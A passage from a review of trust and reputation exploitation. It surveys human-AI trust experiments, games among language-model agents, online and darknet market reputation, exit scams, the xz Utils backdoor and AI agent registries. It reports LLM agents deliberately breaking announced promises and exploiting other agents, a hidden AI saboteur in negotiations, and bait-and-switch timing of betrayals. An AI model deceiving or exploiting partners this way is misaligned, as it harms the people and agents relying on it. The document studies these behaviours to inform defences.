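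The comparison between the two models matters most here, because the model that predicted trust better did significantly more damage. The before-and-after comparison is weaker because no team played all 25 rounds with an honest AI, so tiredness or a change in the questions could account for some of the fall. There was also no team whose AI made as many mistakes at random moments, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing errors well from the effect of making more of them.

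Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, varied the timing of an AI's errors while keeping their number fixed, although the attacker they studied wanted to reduce trust in the AI, not exploit it. Their 225 subjects identified birds in photographs with the AI's help. The attacker made the AI fail on 5 of the first 16 photographs, either at random or on ones where people tended to be confident in their own judgement. In ten later tasks, where the AI was always right, subjects relied on it less if its mistakes had come on the photographs people tended to be confident about. The effect was small, explaining about 2% of the variation in reliance on the AI, and it was not significant on another measure, how often subjects switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it.

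Lu and colleagues also designed an attacker that estimates a person's hidden level of trust and uses the estimate to decide when to attack. It outperformed simpler attackers, but only against simulated people. The result with real subjects is still relevant to bait-and-switch, because it suggests that people judge an adviser mainly by the mistakes they can recognise. If so, an adviser could mislead them on hard questions for some time before they trusted it less.

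### Stakes, warnings and longer relationships

These experiments involved small amounts of money. In the trust game, Dezfouli and colleagues paid 40 cents plus 1 cent for each unit earned, so an investor who sent everything in a round risked 20 cents. People might or might not be more careful with their savings, but pay can change behaviour. In the market game, first-time players whose pay depended on their profit produced 43.1 units on average. Players who received a flat 10 euros produced 48.2, about the same as the unpaid internet players, who competed only for a place on a list of high scores.

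People also treat programs differently from how they treat each other. Dürsch and colleagues compared their results with a similar market game between human players, who produced about 9% less than the equilibrium amount. Against programs, subjects produced 33% more than equilibrium, or 17% more in the paid laboratory version. The researchers suggest that people may care about fairness towards each other, or may expect a person to be harder to fool. *The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms* notes an earlier finding that people are less inclined to honour trust extended by an algorithm. A program that trusts people may therefore be exploited more than a person following the same rule, which is a reason to give it tighter limits on credit than a person would normally use.

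None of the studies in which machines misled people compared warned subjects with unwarned ones, and all the encounters were short. Musaffar and colleagues add that their AI relied on everyone learning the correct answer after each round, while feedback in real work is often late or ambiguous. Such feedback would make it harder for an attacker to track trust and for a team to notice the attack. The only hint about repeated encounters comes from the market game, where people who came back to play the same kind of program generally did better the second time. A person who has met a manipulator once might also learn to handle it, but no one in these experiments played the trained adversary again.

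## Experiments with language-model agents

Experimenters can directly measure how earlier encounters affect a language model's trust. They can have the model play a series of games with a record of the earlier ones, then repeat the series without the record. They treat the difference in its play as the effect of its partner's past conduct. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, uses this comparison to measure trust in a game where checking a teammate's work costs money.

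### Paying to check a teammate

Four agents need a four-part password to escape from a room. Each has an arithmetic puzzle whose answer is one part of the password. An agent can see who has endorsed an answer to each of the other puzzles, but not the answer itself. In each round it can pass, pay a coin to see another puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password made from the endorsed answers. A correct password frees all the surviving agents. A wrong one kills the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers, one agent chosen at random dies. Agents start with four coins and score whatever they have left if they escape, or nothing if they don't.

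Three of the agents are copies of the model under test. The fourth follows a script and answers correctly or wrongly on a schedule Chen chose. The copies never see its wrong answers. They can infer an error only when a volunteer dies, or when an agent that has paid to see the puzzle endorses a different answer.

An agent that skips a check is staking its life on a teammate's answer, so Chen counts fewer checks as more trust. Some models check a lot whatever their partners do. The baseline for each model is therefore a memoryless copy of itself, which reasons normally within a game but carries nothing over to the next. The other copies carry forward a summary of earlier games. Chen ran the series with a reliable partner five times for each model, each series with failures ten times, and the memoryless copies for at least 50 games. These are the average checks per game, with the three copies'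 checks added together:

| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The first four models cut their checks by about 60% to 85% when the partner was always right. The two smaller models changed much less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked almost as often as it did with strangers. Every game had new puzzles, so the copies can't have checked less because they already knew the answers. The drop includes checks on the other copies, which could presumably do simple arithmetic too, so the measure covers trust in the whole team.

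### What a failure costs the partner

With a partner that had a clean record, the models made their full reduction in checking within a few games. If the partner failed in the first game, they reduced their checking only gradually over the ten reliable games that followed, and most never checked as little as they did with a partner that had always been right. After the early failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as often as it would have with a stranger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an exception and checked equally often on average with or without the early failure.

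When the partner answered three games correctly and then failed in the next two, both Claude models became more careful. Over the games in which the partner was right, Sonnet averaged 2.9 checks instead of 2.2, and Opus 2.5 instead of 1.3.

The models also differed in which teammates they checked. After one early failure by the scripted partner, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at that partner's puzzle, up from its usual 7%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 3% to 28%. The Claude models divided their checks roughly as their memoryless copies did, so much of their checking went to teammates that had never failed. In a larger system, this habit would let one bad partner increase the effort of working with all the others.

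### Adjacent and spaced failures

Chen also varied the timing of the failures and gives full figures for the two Claude models. They cover only the games in which the partner was right:

| Games in which the partner failed | Opus: checks per game | Opus: share aimed at the partner | Sonnet: checks per game | Sonnet: share aimed at the partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 0.123 | 2.20 | 0.240 |
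| 1 | 2.11 | 0.246 | 2.19 | 0.247 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.23 | 0.527 | 2.13 | 0.573 |
| 1 and 5 | 2.27 | 0.368 | 2.11 | 0.237 |
| 4 and 5 | 2.51 | 0.274 | 2.87 | 0.388 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.59 | 0.594 | 2.15 | 0.448 |

After the partner failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57.3% of its checks at that partner, compared with 23.7% after failures in games 1 and 5. The total number of checks was nearly the same, so Sonnet checked the partner about 1.2 times a game in the first case and 0.5 times in the second. It also checked a partner that never failed about 0.5 times a game.

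A learner that only counted failures would not behave this way. Under the beta reputation score described earlier, with a forgetting factor of 0.9, a partner that failed in games 1 and 2 would finish the 11 games with a score of 0.80. One that failed in games 1 and 5 would finish with 0.79, because its second failure is more recent. Chen suggests that agents store a partner's history as a short story, in which two failures in a row make the partner "unreliable" but two separate failures do not.

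A simpler reason may be that agents are more likely to be checking after the first failure, so an immediate second failure has a good chance of producing a visible conflict over the partner's puzzle. By game 5 they may be checking less, and then they learn from a volunteer's death only that some part of the password was wrong.

Either way, the result suggests an opening for the con-man attack, because spacing out the betrayals would protect the con-man's reputation as well as give it time to recover. Against Sonnet, three good games between failures were enough.

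The experiment doesn't establish that such an attack would be profitable. The scripted partner gained nothing by failing, didn't choose when to fail and couldn't react to being checked. The victims also lost no more when the failures were spaced. Sonnet's copies averaged 2.70 coins with spaced failures and 2.71 with adjacent ones, and Opus's averaged 2.70 and 2.68. To profit, an attacker would need to betray its partner more often, or a few times when the stakes were high.

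The pattern is also uneven. Sonnet's share fell rather than rose after a third failure in a row, which is probably noise from having only ten runs. Opus aimed fewer checks at a partner that failed in games 4 and 5 than at one that failed in games 1 and 5, although the average for the first partner covers nine games, three of which came before any failure.

A good early record had opposite effects on different models. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at a partner that had failed in games 4 and 5, compared with 55% at one that had failed in games 1 and 2. The corresponding figures were 92% and 82% for GPT-5.1, and 43% and 21% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a manipulator built trust and then defected, its early record would therefore give it some protection with Opus, but the other two models would stay suspicious of it for longer.

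### The cost of never trusting

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never learned to trust its partner, did worst on every schedule. With a partner that was always right, its copies averaged 0.86 coins a game, while GPT-5.1's averaged 3.80. Part of the gap came from Flash spending about 1.9 of each copy's four coins on checks. A copy that spent that much but always escaped would still have kept about 2.1.

The rest of the loss came from indecision. On the schedules with failures, Flash's copies volunteered about half as often as GPT-5.1's and survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1's. Of Flash's deaths, 99% happened because nobody volunteered and 1% because a volunteer gave a wrong password.

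An agent can earn well with a reliable partner without learning to trust it. GPT-5.4 mini adjusted little to a reliable partner but still averaged 3.44 coins with one, slightly more than Opus, because it made few checks from the start. It did worse than Opus when the partner failed twice early on, averaging 2.38 coins compared with 2.68.

The setup also favours trust, because the rules penalise a team that waits and the scripted partner was wrong in at most three of 11 games. Heavy checking would be less harmful in a game where agents could safely decline to act, or where the loss from one betrayal exceeded the gains from many successes.

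### When a check is worth its price

Chen's measure shows only how much an agent checks. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, calculated how much it should check. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check the result, help the partner or take over. The prompt gives the partner's possible behaviour, the cost of each action and the feedback it brings, so they could calculate which action had the lowest expected cost over the remaining stages.

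Newer models have superseded all six in Chen's experiment, and Chu and Huang tested several of the successors:

| Model | Decisions that were best | Scenarios with all three decisions best |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% |
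| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% |

The weaker models often paid for checks they didn't need. In the 32 scenarios where the best first step was to check nothing, Claude Sonnet 5 bought a check in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. All seven models together bought 108 needless checks. Of these, 61 would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have led to a better decision later.

In one scenario, a check cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss from later mistakes by only 0.046, but six of the seven models chose to check. Gemini then got a good result and made the best choices from there on, so anyone judging it by the outcome would have missed that checking was a mistake.

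Models also sometimes responded to evidence in the right direction but too strongly. Chu and Huang gave each model 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence about the partner or in how the partner's results came about. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its decision in every pair, but it chose the best action in both histories in only 86% of pairs. In a scenario about contracts, the best policy was to keep the basic contract after a success and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Sonnet 5 and Gemini used the performance contract after the success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after the failure.

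Too much protection can also stop a learner from finding out whether its partner has changed. In another scenario, the learner can delegate a job to its partner and see how the partner performs, or pay for a backup that completes the job but reveals nothing about the partner. A learner that always buys the backup is safe, but it cannot discover that a bad partner has become reliable.

GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect score shows that a language model can weigh evidence about a partner very well when it has an accurate description of how partners behave. A manipulator would hide that description. The scenarios also don't include a partner that studies the model's policy and chooses its behavior based on it, so a high score is weak evidence that a model would resist bait-and-switch.

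### Promises in repeated games

A partner can also bait a learner with words, which take less effort than building a record of good work. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five agents played ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and chose its real move. It then saw what everyone had done and rated each of the others from 1 ("will definitely defect/lie") to 5. The ratings and a short comment went into its next prompt. The experiment covered six games and used GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, all since superseded, with 20 trials for each combination of game and group.

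The agents often did something other than what they had announced. In groups of a single model, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in one game and 15% in another, and Claude's rate ranged from 62% to zero. In the games with the most broken announcements, the agent's private plan had already described the false announcement more than 90% of the time. The model wrote these plans when asked, so they may not show what determined its choice.

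Broken promises did the most damage in the diner's dilemma, where five diners split the bill equally. A cheap dish is worth 5 and adds 2 to the bill, and an expensive one is worth 10 and adds 8. Each diner gains 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. A single diner who orders the expensive dish gains 6.8 and leaves the others with 1.8 each. A diner who orders the expensive dish gains at least 2 whatever the others do, so 2 is the security value.

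Llama often fell below it. In the groups below, the agent that differed from the other four announced its move first:

| Group | Llama's average | The other model's average | Llama's trust in the other model, early and late |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 | 1.2, then 1.8 |
| One Llama, four Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 | 2.1, then 3.3 |
| Four Llama, one GPT | 2.60 | 4.15 | 1.4, then 1.7 |
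| Four Llama, one Claude | 1.95 | 5.99 | 1.9, then 3.0 |

The gap between the single Llama and its partners appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Llama's low trust in GPT shows that it had registered the broken promises. The averages are consistent with the GPT agents always ordering the expensive dish and Llama still ordering the cheap one in about 31% of rounds. When Llama announced after hearing all the others, its trust in them fell to 1.2 by the end, but its average payoff was only 0.23. Llama didn't protect itself even though the trust rating was in its prompt every time it made a new plan.

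Llama's trust in Claude rose while Claude was profiting at Llama's expense. Shi and colleagues attribute Llama's losses to a mismatch: Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other models treat them as non-binding. This explanation fits the groups with four Claude agents, which had a deception rate of 14%, less well than the groups with four GPT agents, which had a rate of 79%. The averages suggest that the Claude agents ordered the expensive dish nearly every time, so they must usually have said they would. Llama still ordered the cheap one in about half the rounds.

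The trust rating was therefore a poor guide to danger. The prompt told agents to give the top rating to a partner that "reliably follows through", and a partner that openly takes advantage of others meets that description. Agents could also give low ratings to partners that did them little harm. In groups of five Llama agents, nearly all announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They earned almost the full 3 points each, but gave one another an average rating of only 1.1.

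Llama wasn't exploited in every mixture. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents averaged 4.38 and the GPT agents about 1.53. With two Llama agents and three Claude agents, Claude came out ahead again. In most of the other games, the gaps were small or varied with the mixture of agents. A test of one pairing in one game is therefore weak evidence of which model would exploit another in a different group.

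### A saboteur in repeated negotiations

The agents in the diner's dilemma saw every broken promise at the end of the round. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) studied an adversary that hid its goal. Five parties negotiated over a project with five issues and four options for each. A deal passed if four of the five parties, including the proposer, accepted it. Each honest party had private scores for the options and a minimum it needed from a deal. The adversary appeared to be an ordinary party with a high minimum, but did best if no deal passed.

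In every game, at least seven deals met the minimums of all four honest parties, who could pass any of these deals without the adversary's vote. The same parties played 20 games of up to 15 rounds each, and the researchers repeated the series ten times. They concentrated on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both since superseded. The other models they tried either reached a deal nearly every time despite the adversary or often accepted deals below their minimums.

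According to its instructions, the adversary's vote mattered only when it was decisive, and voting with the majority at other times would make it look cooperative. It could therefore build part of a good record without giving anything up, like the poker player who feigns a weakness with calls that cost nothing.

After each game, honest parties updated a trust score for every other party, which started at 0.5 and could range from 0 to 1. They carried only these scores into the next game. The researchers compared three ways of producing the scores. In one, the model counted good and bad conduct, and a program turned the counts into a beta reputation score. In another, the model followed a rubric of five measures, such as how often a party's rejection had been decisive. In the third, the model chose its own criteria.

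The victims soon identified the adversary. By the fifth game, they gave it the lowest score of their four counterparts in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and method. Random scoring would rank it lowest about 25% of the time. Over all 20 games, the beta score was the most consistent, at 89% or higher in every condition. Grok did much better with the rubric than with its own criteria, while Gemini did better with its own criteria.

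Under the beta method, the adversary ranked low but still ended up with a score between 0.42 and 0.51, while honest parties reached 0.75 to 0.80. By score, the adversary would have been hard to tell apart from an honest newcomer, who would start at 0.5. The models reported plenty of good conduct by honest parties but little bad conduct by the adversary.

Models that chose their own criteria gave most weight to consistency and willingness to compromise, and almost none to obstruction, so an adversary that rejected everything could still get credit for being consistent. With instructions on how to use the scores, Grok agents playing tough negotiators gave the adversary an average of 0.56, while those playing flexible ones gave it 0.31. Sarker and colleagues found that the tough negotiators often described steady rejection as predictable and reliable.

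### Why identifying the saboteur was not enough

Noticing the adversary changed how the agents voted. They accepted 46% to 58% of proposals that met their own minimums when they trusted the proposer, and 19% to 42% when they didn't. They also discussed the proposer's credibility more in their private reasoning. But when they had only the scores and a general definition of trust, no method significantly raised the share of games that ended in a deal.

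In most failed games, an honest party proposed a deal that met every honest party's minimum, but one honest party rejected it together with the adversary. This happened in about 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores in the main setting, and in up to 48% of Grok's. The honest party that cast the deciding vote usually ranked the adversary lowest. In only 0.8% of these cases, that party recognised in its reasoning that the adversary's rejection made its own vote decisive.

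This was partly due to the researchers' instructions, which told the tough negotiators to reject deals that barely met their minimum and to ignore time pressure. A saboteur facing more flexible parties would have had fewer chances to let someone else block the deal. Even so, the saboteur profited from how the victims behaved towards one another, and judging the saboteur correctly did not prevent this.

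### Scores with and without instructions

Sarker and colleagues then told the agents what the scores meant and how to use them when proposing and voting. To separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the scores, they also ran games with the instructions but with every score fixed at 0.5 or drawn at random. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in a deal, using the beta method for the real scores:

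| What the honest parties received | Gemini, two tough negotiators | Gemini, one | Grok, two | Grok, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 47.0 | 36.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Scores only | 53.0 | 45.0 | 45.5 | 35.5 |
| Scores and instructions | 50.5 | 46.0 | 50.5 | 68.5 |
| Instructions, all scores 0.5 | 41.5 | 31.0 | 36.5 | 49.0 |
| Instructions, random scores | 46.5 | 33.5 | 46.5 | 55.5 |

The clearest gain was for Grok with one tough negotiator, where scores and instructions together raised the rate by 23 points. Random scores with the same instructions raised it by 10, a difference that could be due to chance. Scores of 0.5 for everyone lowered the rate in three of the four columns. The agents therefore needed both accurate scores and instructions for using them.

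Grok's rate with one tough negotiator rose from 35.5% to 66.0% even when the researchers gave instructed agents the scores that uninstructed agents had produced. This was nearly the full improvement, so better scores did not explain the gain. In this test, tough negotiators rejected fewer acceptable deals and argued more often that the adversary would keep blocking whatever they did. With two tough negotiators, the same test gave a gain of only 3.5 points, which could be chance.

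Gemini gained little from the instructions, although it was better than the other model at identifying the adversary when using its own criteria. In most of its deciding rejections, it either ignored its trust in the proposer or overrode it. A safeguard that works for one model may therefore do nothing for another, even when both have accurate information.

Explicit estimates had mixed results in other studies too. Shi and colleagues' agents also received their own trust ratings before each round, without directions for using them, and Llama kept losing. In 24 of their scenarios, Chu and Huang gave models the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence, which corrected some errors but introduced new ones. Neither study capped an agent's losses to a partner. Bounded credit would do so without relying on the model to draw the right conclusion from a score.

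Sarker and colleagues also tested lower initial trust, using Grok with its own criteria and instructions. Agents that began with a trust of 0.1 in everyone ranked the adversary lowest 14 percentage points more often than agents that began at 0.9. The more suspicious agents reached a deal in 51.5% of games and the more trusting ones in 53.5%, a difference well within the range of chance.

Finally, they recalculated the beta scores from the same records with different forgetting factors. Averaged over the models and conditions, agents would have ranked the adversary lowest in 86.5% of assessments with a factor of 0.5, 91.0% with 0.9 and 89.8% with no forgetting. Even fast forgetting would have lowered accuracy by only a few points. But the adversary had the same goal in all 20 games and, because these were recalculations, couldn't adapt to a shorter memory. The recalculations also don't show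 how quickly the agents would have caught an honest party that changed sides halfway through, or forgiven a saboteur that stopped.

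## Records from markets and open-source projects

In the language-model experiments, researchers scripted the bad partner or chose its goal. Online sellers and software contributors decide for themselves whether to betray someone, with real money or access at stake. Their records show what they did and when, but rarely whether they had planned the betrayal from the start.

### eBay sellers before and after a complaint

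On eBay, buyers rate sellers, and later buyers can see the ratings. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, compiled the histories of a panel of sellers. A seller's sales grew by about 5% a week before its first negative rating and shrank by about 8% a week afterwards. If those rates lasted ten weeks, a seller starting with 100 sales a week would fall to 43 instead of rising to 163.

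Later negative ratings had much less effect on sales than the first, but they arrived 25% faster. One possible reason is that a seller whose sales are already falling has less to lose by neglecting its customers. Buyers may also complain more readily about a seller that someone else has criticised, or the problem behind the first complaint may have continued.

Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Economic models in which sellers build a good reputation and then exploit it predict this pattern, but a seller going bankrupt could produce the same record by failing to deliver and then closing. The threat of a bad rating can deter a seller from cheating, but it can't make a seller deliver if they are unable to. A cap on the amount at risk limits the buyer's loss in both cases.

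*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2004), an earlier version of the study, suggests that sellers with bad records may return under a new identity. Better sellers have more to gain from "buying" a reputation by collecting favourable feedback on purchases before they sell much. Buyers have to do little more than pay, so this feedback is weak evidence of how they will behave when holding other people's money.

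Until May 2008, eBay sellers could respond to a buyer's complaint by rating the buyer negatively, which discouraged buyers from complaining and kept some complaints off the record. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that when ratings became more accurate, existing sellers behaved better and did not leave at a higher rate. Sellers with poor earlier ratings also improved, although they still did worse than the rest. Much of the earlier bad service therefore seems to have been a choice that sellers made because they could get away with it.

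### Exit scams on anonymous markets

On anonymous online markets, which sell mostly illegal drugs, a cheated buyer can't go to court. In an *exit scam*, an established seller takes payments, sends nothing and disappears, or a market's operators close it and keep the money they were holding for users.

Cuevas and Christin (2024), in *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?*, analysed eight online anonymous markets between 2011 and 2023, with about 16,000 seller accounts and four million pieces of feedback. In most of the markets, sellers with better feedback scores lasted longer. But the scores did not predict which sellers would disappear in the next one to three months. Their model predicted this more accurately than raw feedback did.

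A seller planning an exit scam has good reason to keep its score high until the end, so this result is what one would expect if exit scams were common. However, Cuevas and Christin measured disappearances, which would also include honest sellers who retired or were arrested. The study is good evidence that a high score is a poor predictor of whether a seller will disappear in the next few months, but it doesn't show how many sellers left with their customers' money.

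*The economic functioning of online drugs markets* covers more than 1.5 million sales and finds that only a small proportion received bad ratings, so most deals seem to have gone well. Bad ratings led to large falls in sales and to sellers leaving the market. Batikas and Kretschmer (2018), in *Entrepreneurs on the Darknet*, also found that sellers were more likely to leave after negative feedback.

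*Scamming and the Reputation of Drug Dealers on Darknet Markets* gives a less reassuring estimate for Hansa, the second-largest market in March 2017. For three types of drugs, the average chance that a randomly chosen seller would send the goods was just over 83%. The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Choosing at random counts a seller with no customers as much as a seller with thousands, while real buyers tend to avoid sellers with bad ratings.

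The best-known scam by a market's operators took place in March 2015, when the people running Evolution disappeared with an estimated $34 million. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021) uses the closure to measure what a reputation is worth, because sellers who had traded only on Evolution had to start again on a rival market, Agora, or quit. A good seller with an established reputation earned about $1,650 a week in extra revenue. A seller who expects to trade for another year would therefore lose about $86,000 in revenue by cheating everyone and leaving. One who expects the market to close in five weeks would lose only about $8,000, so the same reputation protects buyers much less.

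Operators may reason in the same way. When Abacus, a large market, went offline, its administrator blamed a cyberattack and an influx of users from Archetyp, the previous market leader, which police had recently shut down. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Abacus Market Shutters After Exit Scam, Say Experts*, the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs thought the administrator had probably decided to take the money before the police came for Abacus too. Police action remained a possible explanation. If TRM Labs is right, the market's growth made a betrayal more likely, because the largest markets attract the most police attention.

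Agora became the largest market after Evolution closed. According to *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017), its operators took it offline in August 2015 because of security concerns and returned their users' funds. Both markets had run for more than a year, so users couldn't tell from their age which operators would keep the money. *The economic functioning of online drugs markets* finds no evidence that Evolution's exit scam deterred buyers or sellers.

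### Escrow and limits on new sellers

The main safeguard on these markets is *escrow*, in which the market holds the buyer's payment until the buyer confirms that the goods have arrived. This is a strict form of bounded credit, because the buyer risks nothing with the seller until then, but the buyer has to trust the market with the money.

Users of Evolution may have trusted its operators with far more money than escrow required. The market's sales were about $44 million over 401 days, according to Cuevas and Christin's data. If each payment had stayed in escrow for two weeks, the operators would have held about $1.5 million at any one time. Either the sales estimate misses most of the trade, the $34 million loss estimate is too high, or traders kept large balances on the market unrelated to open orders. If the last explanation is right, traders could have avoided much of the loss by withdrawing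 their money after each sale.

Some sellers ask buyers to give up the protection of escrow. *Measuring the Demand Effects of Formal and Informal Communication* (2018) describes *finalizing early*, where the buyer releases the payment before the seller ships anything. Markets can fine or ban sellers who hide this condition in a listing. Chun (2019), in a course paper on cocaine listings, found a price gap between sales with and without escrow, even though nearly all the sellers had high ratings. Chun interprets the gap as a discount sellers must offer to offset the risk of an exit scam. For example, a 5% discount would compensate a buyer for roughly a one-in-twenty chance of paying and getting nothing. This is only suggestive evidence of what escrow is worth, since the two groups of sellers may have differed in other ways.

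Markets also make it harder to start again under a new name. Opening a seller's account on Agora cost around $500, so a seller who cheated and returned had to steal more than that each time to make a profit. eBay instead limits how much a new seller can list, and raises the limit as the seller builds up a history. Kerr and Cohen's simulations showed that sellers can get around such a limit by repeatedly opening new accounts.

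Such limits also hold back honest newcomers. Cuevas and Christin found that the sellers who eventually earned the most were usually those whose revenue grew quickly at the start, and a strict limit would slow these sellers the most.

Greater caution among buyers can have the same effect. Chua (2021) studied the Dream market during Operation Bayonet, in which police took down a market and then ran an impersonation campaign. The takedown had no significant effect on trust, but the impersonation reduced it. Chua estimates that the operation widened the gap in average revenue between five-star and four-star sellers by 32.5 percentage points. Sales became concentrated among fewer sellers, and new sellers found it harder to enter.

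### The xz Utils backdoor

In open-source software, a stranger can earn access instead of money. Many versions of the Linux operating system include xz Utils, a free program for compressing files. Its lead maintainer, Lasse Collin, had worked on it and its predecessor since 2005. In late 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan, presumably a pseudonym, began sending small fixes and improvements.

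*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 contributions by Jia Tan to several projects. If all of them had been honest, the beta reputation score described earlier would have been 0.998, and one betrayal would have lowered it only to 0.996.

In April 2022, after Jia Tan submitted another change, an account named Jigar Kumar complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow to release new versions. Collin came under sustained pressure in these discussions. The same person or group may have run both accounts. If so, the manipulator was building a good record while also creating demand for someone to take over.

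According to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), Jia Tan first approved a change alone in December 2022, about a year after starting to contribute. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) describes how Jia Tan later became the main contributor, announced new releases and answered users' questions. By January 2024, Jia Tan also controlled the project's website. The two versions released on February 24 and March 9 contained a *backdoor*, a hidden way into other people's computers.

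Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the compromise by chance at the end of March, after he traced unusually slow remote logins on a test system to xz Utils. By then, the first bad version had been out for about five weeks, and a recent release of Fedora, one of the main versions of Linux, included it. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 software packages for Debian and Ubuntu, two other versions of Linux, used xz Utils.

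The project had in effect given Jia Tan *staged permissions*, a form of bounded credit in which a contributor first proposes changes for others to check, and later gains the right to approve changes and publish releases. The attacker therefore had to do about a year of useful work before being able to approve changes. The stages may also have deterred less patient attackers, though we can't tell from a single case. But each stage let Jia Tan do more, and the last removed almost all limits.

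*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes that several people review every change, so that no one can act alone, however good their record. This would have made the attack harder, but small projects often don't have several reviewers, and a manipulator could supply some of them. In June 2023, a new account named Hans Jansen submitted changes that the backdoor later relied on. *Wolves in the Repository* points out that these changes could have been a genuine contribution. But if one person controls two accounts, they may be able to give both approvals that a two-reviewer rule requires.

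*Wolves in the Repository* also argues that this kind of conduct is still hard to distinguish from an enthusiastic, honest contributor's. The patience involved suggests a plan, but the early contributions would look the same if someone had later recruited Jia Tan or taken over the account.

The case also doesn't show how common such attacks are. Freund discovered it because he noticed a short delay, and a similar attack that nobody noticed would not be in any record. Market ratings have the same gap, because a buyer who doesn't realise that a seller has diluted the goods may leave a good rating.

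### Registries of AI agents

The first field data on reputation among AI agents come from ERC-8004, the blockchain registry described earlier. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers about 173,000 agents registered on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base between January and May 2026. Only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and a working service.

At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. Ratings can also be almost any number. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero.

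Limiting ratings to a maximum of 100 would not solve the problem. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, the number of perfect ratings needed to raise the average to 90 is

*n* × (90 − *m*) / (100 − 90), rounded up.

An agent with ten ratings and an average of 80 needs ten perfect ones, which would cost less than three cents in total at the median cost on Base. The typical agent in the study needed only one. When fake ratings are this cheap, a manipulator has little reason to build trust through months of honest work.

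The study flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as possibly coordinated because their accounts traced back to the same original source of funds. A shared source suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, since unrelated people might get their first funds from the same exchange. Without the flagged reviews, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base would have had no ratings. Among agents that would still have had ratings, the flagged reviews typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

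The study did not examine whether any clients lost money as a result. The sums were small, with agents on Base receiving a median of $0.70 in payments. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) also covers only identities and feedback, because the registry's section for independent checks of agents' work was still nearly empty. There still seem to be no field data on AI agents that earned trust through real work and then betrayed it.

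*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes limiting losses without scores. Each agent limits how much it trusts each agent it knows, and a payment to a stranger must pass along a chain of these relationships. Suppose honest agents have only two links to a manipulator's accounts, each with a $10 limit. Together they have at most $20 at risk, even if the manipulator creates thousands of accounts that vouch for one another. This addresses a weakness of the simple caps described at the start, which a betrayer could escape by returning under a new name.

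A payment uses up part of the limit on every link in its chain. Good or neutral feedback from the payer restores that part, while bad feedback permanently removes it. A malicious buyer could therefore use false complaints to lower the limits on links between honest agents, but it would first have to pay honest sellers to reach those links. With chains of at most four links, each dollar paid this way can destroy at most three dollars of trust between honest agents.

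Losses stayed within the limit in simulated attacks with up to 10,000 fake identities, on a network that Zhang and colleagues partly derived from real Ethereum transactions. A provider could still do good work at first and then use up the whole limit in a single betrayal. Approving a typical payment also costs about 4 to 21 cents, a large part of the $0.70 that the median agent on Base had received in total.
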